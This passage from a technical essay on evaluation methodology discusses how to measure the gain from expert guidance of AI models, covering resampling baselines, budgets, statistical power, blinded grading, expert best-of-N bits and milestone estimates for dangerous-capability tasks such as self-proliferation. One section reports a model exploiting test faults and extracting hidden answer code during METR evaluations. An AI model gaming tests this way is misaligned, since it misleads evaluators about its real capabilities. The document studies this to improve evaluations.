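An average score would mislead here too, because most first failures are on hard tasks. If the model solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is also 30%, but only 61% of its first failures would be followed by a success within five more tries. The resampling arm therefore has to run on the actual tasks.

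If only wrong answers are sent back, the model can infer that its answer was wrong, and that information alone can raise its score considerably. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six frontier models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one condition, the model learned only that its answer "has been saved". In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, repeated submission added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the gains were 5.3 and 7.5 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both conditions gave credit if any submission was right, so even the 9.3-point gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right one. The generic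 comment should therefore give the same verdicts as the expert. Otherwise, any gains from the verdicts will be attributed to her guidance.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows that the same feedback can look helpful or harmful depending on the comparison. Verma gave three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder up to eight retries on programming problems they had failed. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 56.6% of the problems at first and 68.8% after retries with test results, a gain of 12.2 points. But it reached 74.9% when it started afresh on each retry. When it saw its failed program and was told only that the program was wrong, it also reached 68.8%, so adding the test results made no difference.

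Verma attributes this to anchoring. The three models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries when they were shown the failed one, compared with 2–14% when they weren't. The penalty shrank as the models' first attempts improved and was no longer statistically significant at seven billion weights, so it may not apply to a frontier model. It is still a good reason not to show the model its failed attempt in the resampling arm. The evaluator should also check that the model's sampling is random enough. With randomness turned off, Verma's models returned exactly the same program every time, which would have made resampling look useless.

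*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of feedback from the effect of retrying, using thirteen open models that took turns as student and adviser. The table shows average accuracy within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

| Tasks | Retries without feedback | Feedback from the same model | Feedback from the best adviser |
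|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% (+20.7) | 48.6% (+24.7) | 60.5% (+36.9) |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% (+17.8) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 68.7% (+35.1) |
| Linguistic puzzles | 12.0% (+7.6) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) |
| ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles | 18.2% (+11.6) | 26.9% (+17.1) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

Retries alone produced between 43% and 56% of the gain seen with the best adviser. The rest of the gain is good evidence that feedback can add something beyond retries, although the advisers were all models. The figures in the last column are also somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues picked the best adviser for each student by its results. In an expert study, the evaluator should choose the AI critic by its results on the tuning tasks and keep it for the final tasks.

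### Equal budgets

The guided and resampling arms can't be matched on attempts, tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and time all together. A model that rereads its failed attempt and a page of comments uses more tokens per try than one that starts over. Giving both arms five tries therefore gives the guided arm more computing, while giving them the same number of tokens allows the resampling arm more tries.

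McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance as a curve over a wide range of budgets, so that readers can compare the arms at the budget they care about. For a single headline figure, total tokens are probably the fairest measure, provided the count includes everything the model reads. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses a simple method to match token use. Language models proposed motifs to explain play in the two games, either with or without feedback on earlier proposals. For each control condition, the researchers kept only as many of the first proposals as brought total token use closest to that of the run with feedback. Eleven of the twelve matches were within 5% for each control. At matched token use, feedback beat independent proposals for three of the four models.

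One run in that experiment hit a token limit and ended 22.9% below its target. Verma found a similar fault, a token limit that restricted one arm but not another, and fixed it before running the experiment. An evaluator should check how often each arm hits its limits, because a difference in truncated answers can look like a difference in skill.

The comparison must also account for the expert's time. The statistician spent 220 minutes on her three rounds. At the rates in Anthropic's study of automated researchers, her time cost 550 dollars, enough to run one automated researcher for about 137 hours, excluding hardware. Giving the automatic arm only as much computing as the expert's arm used tests whether her advice contained something useful, while also giving it the value of her fee tests whether she was worth hiring. The definition of $\Delta$ includes her fee in the common budget $B$,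 so the main estimate should include it too.

### The main estimate

The main estimate is the difference on held-out tasks between the setup that the expert tuned and the best automatic setup, at equal budget. For $n$ tasks,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_{X,i} - s_{A,i}\right),$$

where $s_{X,i}$ is the score of the expert's frozen setup on task $i$ and $s_{A,i}$ is the score of the automatic one. The evaluator chooses the automatic setup on the tuning tasks. If she picked the highest of several automatic scores on the final tasks instead, luck would inflate the baseline and make the expert look worse.

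$\Delta$ is never negative, but its estimate can be, either by chance or because the expert's setup really is worse than the automatic one.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, which makes it possible to calculate how far a score might be off by chance. If each setup attempts $n$ different tasks once and succeeds on shares $p_X$ and $p_A$ of them, the standard error of the difference is

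$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_X(1-p_X) + p_A(1-p_A)}{n}}.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose the automatic setup solves 30% of tasks and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 45%. She accepts a 5% risk of a false positive and wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. These choices correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of tasks she needs is

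$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{0.15^2} \approx 160$$

in each arm, or 320 in total. Few fields have 320 unpublished expert-level tasks to spare.

The evaluator needs far fewer tasks if both setups attempt the same ones and the analysis uses the difference on each task. Suppose both setups solve the same 25% of the tasks, neither solves another 50%, only the expert's setup solves 20%, and only the automatic one solves 5%. The scores are again 45% and 30%, but the variance of the difference falls from 0.4575 to $0.25 - 0.15^2 = 0.2275$. About 80 tasks are now enough, because a task that is easy or hard for both setups no longer adds noise. Pairing should work especially well here, since both setups use the same model.

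Repeated attempts reduce a different kind of noise, the luck of a single run. In Miller's formula for paired tasks,

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_X^2/K_X + \sigma_A^2/K_A}{\delta^2},$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to be detected, $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference across tasks, $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$ are the variances between runs on the same task with each setup, and $K_X$ and $K_A$ are the numbers of attempts per task with each setup.

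We can use this to check the 8-point gain after the statistician's advice, which was measured on 40 tasks with five attempts each. Suppose the model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, and the chances before and after her advice have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error is about 5 points and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 18, so her advice may have had no effect. Detecting an 8-point gain with 80% power would take about 120 tasks with five attempts each, or about 60 tasks with twenty attempts each. The second option needs more runs in total but half as many tasks, and good tasks are usually harder to get than runs.

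These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. Models tend to get questions about the same dataset or text right or wrong together, so those questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The software library *evalci* (2026) can do both paired and clustered comparisons. A good check on the whole analysis is to run the automatic setup twice and treat the two runs as separate arms. If the analysis repeatedly finds a difference between these identical setups, the error bars are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind on two samples of one model.

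### From three experts to experts in general

A study with three experts and a thousand tasks can measure precisely what those three people achieved, but it gives much weaker evidence about what a fourth would achieve. One statistician may be good at reading transcripts, and another may write instructions that confuse the model.

A *random effect* for the expert takes this into account. It treats the gain from expert $j$ as $\delta + u_j$, where $\delta$ is the average gain across all such experts and $u_j$ is that person's deviation from it. If $u_j$ has variance $\tau^2$ and $m$ experts each tune their own copy of the setup, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

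$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{v}{n},$$

where $v/n$ is the part that comes from the sample of tasks. More tasks shrink only $v/n$, and only more experts can shrink $\tau^2/m$.

Suppose three experts' setups gain 2, 8 and 20 points on a held-out set so large that task noise hardly matters. The average gain of 10 points is nearly exact for these three people, but as an estimate for experts in general it has a standard error of 5.3 points. Three people also give a poor estimate of how much experts vary, so the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, from −13 to 33. Ten experts with the same average and spread would give an interval from 3 to 17.

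Zhang, Knight and colleagues used random effects for participants when they compared novices' written responses. But random effects can't make up for a narrow choice of people. If all ten experts came from the evaluator's own laboratory, the interval would describe only people like them. And if the evaluator reports only the best of three experts, luck inflates the result, just as it does when an evaluator reports only the best of many automatic methods.

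### Why the expert should also work alone

Research on people working with AI shows that leaving out a comparison group is misleading. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.23$).

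Two tasks from a single study in their review illustrate the problem:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, a researcher who didn't test the AI alone would have reported a 14-point gain from working together, when the people had made the AI's results worse. On the birds, a researcher who didn't test the people alone might have reported 17 points of hidden ability in the AI, although the people alone already beat it by 8 points. Working together did help on the birds, since the pair beat both the people and the AI by at least 9 points, but measuring that gain requires all three scores.

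This pattern held across the review. Human-AI combinations did better than either alone when the human was stronger ($g = 0.46$), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simpler than today's language models, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022–23 alone. But the same team found the loss again in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger review of generative AI that covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score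 for the AI alone, so more than 90% could not show whether the human had helped or hindered it. AI agents searched for, read and coded the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

The biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues points to the same conclusion. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but the models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

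The sizes of these effects don't carry over to expert rounds. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the human made the final decision, whereas in an expert round the model writes the final answer. The review also excluded tasks that a human or an AI could not attempt alone, and an undiscovered capability might well be found on such a task. If the expert and the model both fail alone but succeed together, neither one's solo score can explain the success. If the expert could solve the problem without the model in the time she spends on her comments, the joint success is weak evidence about the model. Estimating how much of the solution she supplied then requires measuring the bits of help.

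People may also need practice to help well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where people received feedback on whether the answers were right. Results were tentatively better with this feedback ($g = 0.12$) than without it ($g = -0.17$), but neither figure clearly differed from zero, and no experiment had varied the feedback directly. An evaluator can let experts see how their changes affect results on the tuning tasks, as long as the non-experts get the same chance to learn.

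### When a pass isn't a success

A score can also rise because the model cheats. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a skilled human needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited faults in the test, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts attempts that exploit such faults.

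| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

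Cheating is a particular problem for comparisons between arms, because experts change the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the instructions, and METR believes that both can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expert's setup passes 45 of 100 final tasks, 12 of them by cheating, and the automatic setup passes 38, 2 of them by cheating. The expert is 7 points ahead if cheats count as successes, but 3 points behind (33 passes to 36) if they count as failures. If the evaluator excludes the cheated attempts, the two are nearly level at 37.5% and 36.7%. An instruction such as "don't stop until every test passes" could easily produce this pattern.

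The evaluator should define cheating before the final run, look for it equally hard in every arm, and report the result under all three rules. If the sign of the difference depends on the rule, the study hasn't shown that the expert helped.

### Protecting the result from the evaluator

Graders who know that an answer came from the expert's arm may look harder for its merits. Blinded grading prevents this. The evaluator removes the comments, earlier attempts and labels, shuffles the answers from all arms, and gives them to graders who took no part in the tuning. The expert shouldn't be one of them, since she would recognise her own suggestions. Tests scored by a program don't need blind graders, but the people who decide which runs were broken or count as cheating should not know the arm either. In the biology study, the language models that coded the novices' written responses did not know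 which group each response came from. The researchers who ran the sessions could not see the results until the end. They also had no access to the correct answers, except on two public benchmarks.

With seven arms and several ways to count a success, an evaluator can also find a favourable result by trying many comparisons. If the expert's arm were no better than the six others, and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26%. Reporting only the comparison that worked is *selective reporting*, and trying different analyses until one becomes significant is *p-hacking*. Preregistration lets readers detect both by comparing the report with the plan.

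*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for this: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. At the end of the planning phase, before collecting the full data, the evaluator submits the plan to a repository that records the date. Evaluators may change their plans and explore the data freely, provided they say so, and the final step is to report and explain every departure from the plan. The plan can stay private, which may be necessary for tests of dangerous skills, although outsiders then have to trust whoever holds it. For a study of expert rounds, the plan should at least state the main comparison, the number of tasks and experts, the rule for choosing the automatic setup, the budget for each arm and how cheating will be handled.

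The plan should also specify when testing ends. If an evaluator checks for significance after each fifth of the data and stops at the first positive result, the risk of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping early can still be valid. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends a run when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing, whether the score is good or bad. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The tool needs the tasks in random order, because a run that started with the easy ones would stop at a score that is too high. It also requires more data when the success rate appears to be below 1%, because a single success could then be the most important result of the test. An evaluator comparing two setups can do the same by deciding in advance how narrow the interval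 around their difference has to be.

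## Measuring how much help the expert gave

A model that succeeds with an expert's guidance may have needed one nudge, or the expert may have steered it at every step. Comparing the experiment's arms doesn't show which, so the evaluator also has to report how much help the expert gave. The most formal measure counts this help in *bits*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among 32 such options carries five bits, because $2^5 = 32$.

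### Expert best-of-N

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method called *expert best-of-N* in a 2024 paper on testing models for dangerous abilities. They used it on tasks an AI agent might need to do to spread and support itself, such as setting up an email account or a Bitcoin wallet.

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, includes a version of these tasks. According to its documentation, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, the expert steps in only if the agent has failed a stage of the task in all ten unguided runs. She then guides it one action at a time:

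1. The model proposes $N$ possible next actions (16 by default).
2. The software ranks them by the probability that the model assigns to each, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and picks the first action that she expects to make progress.
4. If that action has rank $i$, the evaluator charges the model $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help.
5. The agent carries out the action, and the cycle repeats.

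The expert can only choose among actions that the model proposed, not type comments, so she can't tell it anything it was unable to write itself. This makes answer leakage much less of a problem than in an ordinary expert round. A low total amount of help suggests that the agent was close to managing alone.

The charge comes from information theory. If an option has probability $q$, an efficient code uses $-\log_2 q$ bits to name it, so unlikely options take more bits. To apply this rule, the evaluator has to assume in advance how likely the expert is to pick each rank. Phuong and colleagues assumed

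$$P(i) = \frac{1}{i(i+1)} = \frac{1}{i} - \frac{1}{i+1}.$$

When we add up these probabilities, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(i) = 1 - \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

The probabilities sum to a value that approaches 1 as the list gets longer, as they should. Rank $i$ then counts as $-\log_2 P(i) = \log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help. This gives 1 bit for the first action on the list, 2.585 for the second, 3.585 for the third and 8.09 for the sixteenth.

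Suppose an agent needs five actions to finish a task, and the expert picks ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2. The total charge is

$$1 + 1 + 3.585 + 1 + 2.585 = 9.17 \text{ bits},$$

and converting it back into a probability gives

$$2^{-9.17} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{576}.$$

This is the probability that someone drawing ranks at random from the assumed distribution would make the same five choices. It is not the same as the agent's chance of completing the task alone.

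### Why bits don't give a success rate

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the two probabilities directly. They chose ten short tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could sometimes complete, measured the true success rates with 100 unguided runs per task, and then applied expert best-of-N in three runs per task. Every best-of-N estimate was too low, and the estimates had little correlation with the true rates.

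One reason is that even an obvious step counts as one bit of expert help, which halves the estimated chance of success. In the simplest task, the model had to submit the number 1, then keep doubling it and submitting the result. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 96% of its unguided runs, but the expert best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, almost exactly what eight first-place choices would give ($1/2^8 = 1/256$).

Expert best-of-N resembles *importance sampling*, a way to study rare events by making them happen more often and then correcting for the interference. The correction should be an outcome's true probability divided by its probability under the interference. When nearly all of the model's proposals would work, the expert's choice changes little and the correction should be close to 1, but the best-of-N correction is never more than 1/2 per step, so it is too small in such cases.

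Højmark and colleagues also argue that no formula could reliably convert bits into success rates. Suppose an easy task requires few bits and a hard one requires many. If trivial steps are added to the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after fixing a bug, each step adds a bit but hardly changes the success rate. Eventually both tasks require the same number of bits, although the model still succeeds far more often on the easy one. A different assumption about ranks might reduce this problem, but they don't expect it to go away.

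The assumption matters a great deal, however. Here is what the same five choices would cost under three different ones:

| Assumed probability of rank $i$ | Total charge | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1/2^i$ | 8 bits | 1 in 256 |
| $1/(i(i+1))$ | 9.17 bits | 1 in 576 |
| 1/16 for each of 16 ranks | 20 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The score also depends on the expert. If a second expert had accepted the first proposal at the third step, the total would have been 6.58 bits and the implied probability 1 in 96. One guided run gives a single number without a confidence interval, so the evaluator can't tell whether a difference of 2.58 bits between two models reflects the models, the expert or luck. Repeating the runs with several experts would help but cost more.

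Ranking messages by probability also tends to place longer ones lower, whatever their merits, because the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An agent that writes out a careful plan before acting could therefore appear to need more bits of help from the expert than one that writes a terse command. The evaluator also needs access to these probabilities, which some providers of commercial models don't supply.

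Bits are more useful for comparing two models on the same task with the same expert. Reporting the number of steps also helps. In the example, 5 of the 9.17 bits are the minimum for any five-step run, and only the other 4.17 come from proposals the expert rejected. Trivial steps inflate the total but not this excess, though the excess still isn't a success rate.

### Splitting the task into milestones

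Before turning to an expert, Phuong and colleagues tried to measure rare successes with the *milestone method*. A milestone is a stage that the agent has to complete before it can start the next one. For the Bitcoin task, the milestones were downloading the software, creating a wallet and generating an address. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it gets through. If $m_j$ is the success rate at milestone $j$, given that the earlier ones are complete, the estimated success rate for the whole task is

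$$P = m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_n.$$

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each one 5% of the time, so that it completes the whole task on average once in 400 runs. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. If she runs each milestone 100 times, she will probably see about five successes at each and can multiply the two rates. This takes about the same amount of computing, because each run covers only part of the task, and the variance of the estimate is roughly a tenth as large.

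The multiplication is valid only if the agent has to follow the planned route. When Højmark and colleagues required agents to submit the right value at every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one of ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, that number rose to seven. The agents had found other routes to the answer, such as solving a problem in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour. Real projects usually offer more routes than these small tasks did, so the milestone method will tend to underestimate a capable agent.

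The prepared state can also contain hidden help, because an agent that inherits an expert's work starts from better material than it would have produced itself. On the hardest of the ten tasks, the milestone estimate was 0.1% when the agent continued from its own work and 4.3% when the second stage started from a human-written solution. In complete runs, the agent met every milestone 1% of the time. An evaluator should therefore log a human-written starting point as expert help, even if nobody speaks to the agent afterwards.

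Ten failed runs at a milestone are also weak evidence that the agent needs help. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time has a 5.6% chance of failing ten times in a row. Across many milestones, some agents will get expert help only because they were unlucky.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, examined how much a record of failures can rule out. In DeepMind's tests, two Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten unguided runs at all four milestones of a task called "Implement paper". How many attempts could such an agent make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%? At 97.5% confidence, the record supports at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. (An attempt here means one try at one milestone.)

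Both figures depend on the assumption that no attempt in real use, whatever came before it, is more likely to succeed than the tests from prepared states indicated. This assumption could fail if the agent learns from its failures or if a user gives it expert advice. An agent's failure on every unguided attempt is therefore weak evidence of what it could do with an expert's help.

### Counting the useful proposals

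The researchers who criticised expert best-of-N also proposed an alternative, the *expert completion ratio*. The expert again reads the model's proposals at each step, but now she counts how many would make progress, then picks the best one to continue with. The share of useful proposals serves as the success rate for that step, and multiplying the shares across all steps gives an estimate of the success rate for the whole task.

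For example, suppose that 9, 8, 3, 10 and 5 out of ten proposals are useful at the five steps. The estimate is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 10.8\%.$$

The ranks of the first useful proposals could easily still be 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, and expert best-of-N would then give the same agent an estimate of 0.17%. Under the newer method, a step where every proposal works doesn't lower the estimate, which removes the main fault of the older method.

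The table compares all three estimates with the true success rates, graded on the final answer.

| Task | True rate | Milestones | Expert completion ratio | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a script twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36.4% | 29.8% | 5.0% |
| Marathon to the Moon | 25% | 17.6% | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 64.8% | 13.8% |
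| Secret Santa puzzle | 48% | 31.7% | 36.4% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 95% | 76.9% | 69.6% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number | 29% | 24.8% | 36.6% | 1.7% |
| Volume of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 23.9% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 0.4% |

On average, the expert completion ratio missed the true rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 55 for expert best-of-N and 14 for milestones. Its correlation with the true rates was 0.75, compared with 0.21 for expert best-of-N. It still underestimated the true rate on eight of the ten tasks, and it was off by 67 points on the freon task.

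The new method makes two doubtful assumptions. It treats a proposal that the expert rejects as a dead end, although models often recover from a poor step, and more capable models will probably recover more often. It also assumes that every useful proposal leads to an equally good position. Since the expert continues with the best one, later steps may look easier than they would be for the agent alone. The first assumption lowers the estimate and the second raises it, but the two errors may not cancel.

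The completion ratio also requires the expert to read more. In the example with ranks 1, 1, 3, 1 and 2, she has to read all fifty proposals, whereas expert best-of-N requires only eight. Such methods are needed for rare successes, but the test covered only tasks on which the models succeeded at least 3% of the time, because measuring much rarer successes would have cost too much. The researchers advised against using any of these estimates for critical decisions, except the plain success rate in complete runs.

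Their later paper leaves out the completion ratio and recommends adapting methods that physicists and engineers use for rare events. In one of these, weighted ensemble sampling, a program copies the runs that are making progress, drops some of the others and adjusts the weight of each run so that the final estimate stays correct. No expert has to choose which runs to copy, but the program needs a way to measure progress.

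### A menu of comments

Bits have another use that doesn't depend on estimating success rates. We can add an argument of our own here, which needs only elementary probability. Suppose that the evaluator writes a list of $M$ comments before anyone sees the problems. After each failed attempt, the expert sends the model one comment from the list, and the model then succeeds with probability $p$. Now replace the expert with a program that picks a comment at random. With probability $1/M$ it picks the comment that she would have sent, and the model then does as well as it did with her. The program's success rate is therefore

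$$p_{\text{random}} \ge \frac{p}{M}.$$

If the expert chooses from a menu of 32 comments, such as "check the units" or "test the claim on small cases", each choice gives the model at most five bits of information. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the expert's comment, it succeeds at least 2.5% of the time with a random one, because a random choice matches the expert's one time in 32.

If a verifier can recognise a right answer, the program can return to the failed attempt and try all 32 comments separately. One of them is the comment the expert would have chosen, so the chance that at least one try succeeds is at least 80%. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents a try, the search costs $16, the same as a little over six minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour. With a verifier, then, a five-bit comment can't bring out an ability that 32 automatic tries would miss. The expert may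 still save money, but she doesn't add to $\Delta$ if the budget covers the search.

Several rounds make the search much harder. Three rounds with the same menu allow $32^3 = 32{,}768$ sequences of comments, or 15 bits. Trying them all would take 33,824 attempts and cost about $17,000. If a program can also recognise partial progress, it can keep the best attempt after each round and may need only 96 attempts. An expert who can recognise partial progress in a failed attempt is therefore most valuable when no program can. Without any verifier, the program has 32 answers and no way to choose among them, so the expert's judgement may be worth a lot.

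The bound depends on how the evaluator writes the menu. If an expert writes 32 comments after reading the problem, the list itself may contain half the solution. If the expert is free to stay silent, the evaluator also has to count silence as an option.

This bound is not useful for free-text feedback. With a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $10^{60}$ possible strings of 20 words, so a 20-word comment could carry up to 199 bits, and dividing $p$ by $10^{60}$ gives a number too small to be useful. The true amount of help is far smaller, because most of those strings are nonsense and many of the sensible ones mean the same thing, but nobody knows how to count the alternatives an expert considered. Length is also a poor measure of help, since the five words "Use the least common multiple" may be enough to solve a problem, while a page of general encouragement may not help at all.

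An evaluator can get around this by testing a shortened version of the advice. The expert writes whatever she likes. Someone then replaces her comment with the closest one on the menu and reruns the model from the same failed attempt. If the model does as well with the menu comment, five bits were enough. If it does much worse, the rest of the text mattered, and the evaluator should check whether that text contained a good explanation or part of the answer.

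The same argument gives a safe but weak bound for expert best-of-N. Picking one of 16 sampled actions at random is equivalent to letting the model act alone. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ when an expert guides $k$ steps, its unguided success rate from the same starting point is at least $p/16^k$. This bound is less than one in a million for five guided steps, but 5% for one guided step and $p = 0.8$. An evaluator who wants to use the guided score to infer what the model can do alone should have the expert guide as few steps as possible.

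### Simpler records

Most expert rounds involve free text, so the evaluator has to rely on simpler records. One is a list of the milestones the model completed with and without help. Suppose a model completes four of five milestones alone and needs two comments to pass the other. Recording this is more informative than recording "success with help", and it also shows where a better tool or prompt might replace the expert. Unlike the milestone method, this kind of record requires no multiplication.

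The evaluator should also record the number and type of interventions, using the ladder of help to separate a bare verdict from a method or a piece of the answer. A count alone is easy to distort, because an expert can put ten corrections into one message. Including the full text of each comment lets readers judge its type. Some interventions are easy to overlook. For instance, the Inspect version of the DeepMind tasks has a human approve every action, mainly to stop the agent from sending spam or deleting files. A refusal indicates to the agent that it should try something else, so the evaluator should log it even if its purpose was safety.

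Expert minutes measure how long the expert worked, but they are a poor measure of how much information she gave, since she may spend an hour finding an error that takes ten seconds to describe. In the invented clinical trials example, the statistician worked for 220 minutes and gave one useful instruction about method, which took 70 of those minutes. Evaluators rarely publish such figures. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its work on time horizons and put less effort into the others. A reader can't tell how much of the difference between the two groups of models came from the extra tuning. The same paper cites scores of 33% and 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a set of programming tasks, with "low" and "high" elicitation. Those labels don't show how many more hours of work the extra 29 points took.

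### Compute-equivalent gain

A different approach compares the improvement with what developers could have achieved by training a bigger model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this measure the *compute-equivalent gain*. It takes four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model that developers trained with an amount of computing $C$.
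2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement, such as a new tool or prompt.
3. Estimate the amount of training compute, $C'$, that an ordinary model would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

One example is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and arithmetic, so its gain on those tests was more than 20. On translation, its gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, although it had a translation tool.

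Davidson and colleagues estimated gains for more than a dozen techniques from published results. Most were above 5 and some were above 20. The largest, above 3,900, was for training models to follow instructions, but it was based on how much human raters liked the answers, which the training had optimised. The estimates all exclude human labour. For one technique, people had labelled 800,000 steps of mathematical reasoning, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds a step. In a study of expert help, leaving out the expert's time would make the measure misleading.

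The compute-equivalent gain also depends on how quickly scores rise with training compute. Suppose an expert's changes raise a score by 8 points. If models of that family gain 15 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the compute-equivalent gain is $10^{8/15} \approx 3.4$. If the family has nearly stopped improving on that test and gains only 2 points per tenfold increase, the same 8 points are equivalent to $10^{8/2} = 10{,}000$ times the compute. Davidson and colleagues had this problem in their data, where one calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

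The measure is harder to use today than it was in 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the techniques in the survey date from 2022 and 2023. It also cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after training were worth a further factor of 3 per year, but this is an average across many techniques and can't be applied to one expert's advice. Developers of frontier models often don't publish their training compute, and they now spend much of it on reinforcement learning, so it is less clear what "an ordinary model" would be. Many current tests also require an agent to run code or browse the web, which a bare model can't do at any size. Davidson and colleagues accept that the measure has no meaning for these tests and suggest comparing two agent designs instead.

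For a model with fixed weights, inference compute is usually a better measure of the expert's help. The evaluator can estimate how many unguided attempts would match one guided attempt. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time alone and 41% of the time after a comment, the comment was worth five attempts, provided that a verifier can pick out the right one. For a whole benchmark, the evaluator can make the same comparison using a curve of score against tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold for their curves and regard the results as a conservative lower bound, so a better scaffold might match the expert with fewer tokens. If the curve levels off below the guided score, no tested number of extra attempts matches the expert's help. That is much stronger evidence that her help mattered than finding it was worth a large number of attempts.

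### Choosing a measure

No single figure covers the information, the effort and the effect, so the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model succeed alone? | Success rate in complete unguided runs | Needs too many runs when success is rare |
| How likely is a rare success? | Milestone method | Misses other routes to the goal |
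| Which of two models needs less steering on one task? | Expert best-of-N bits, with the number of steps | Depends on the expert and gives no success rate |
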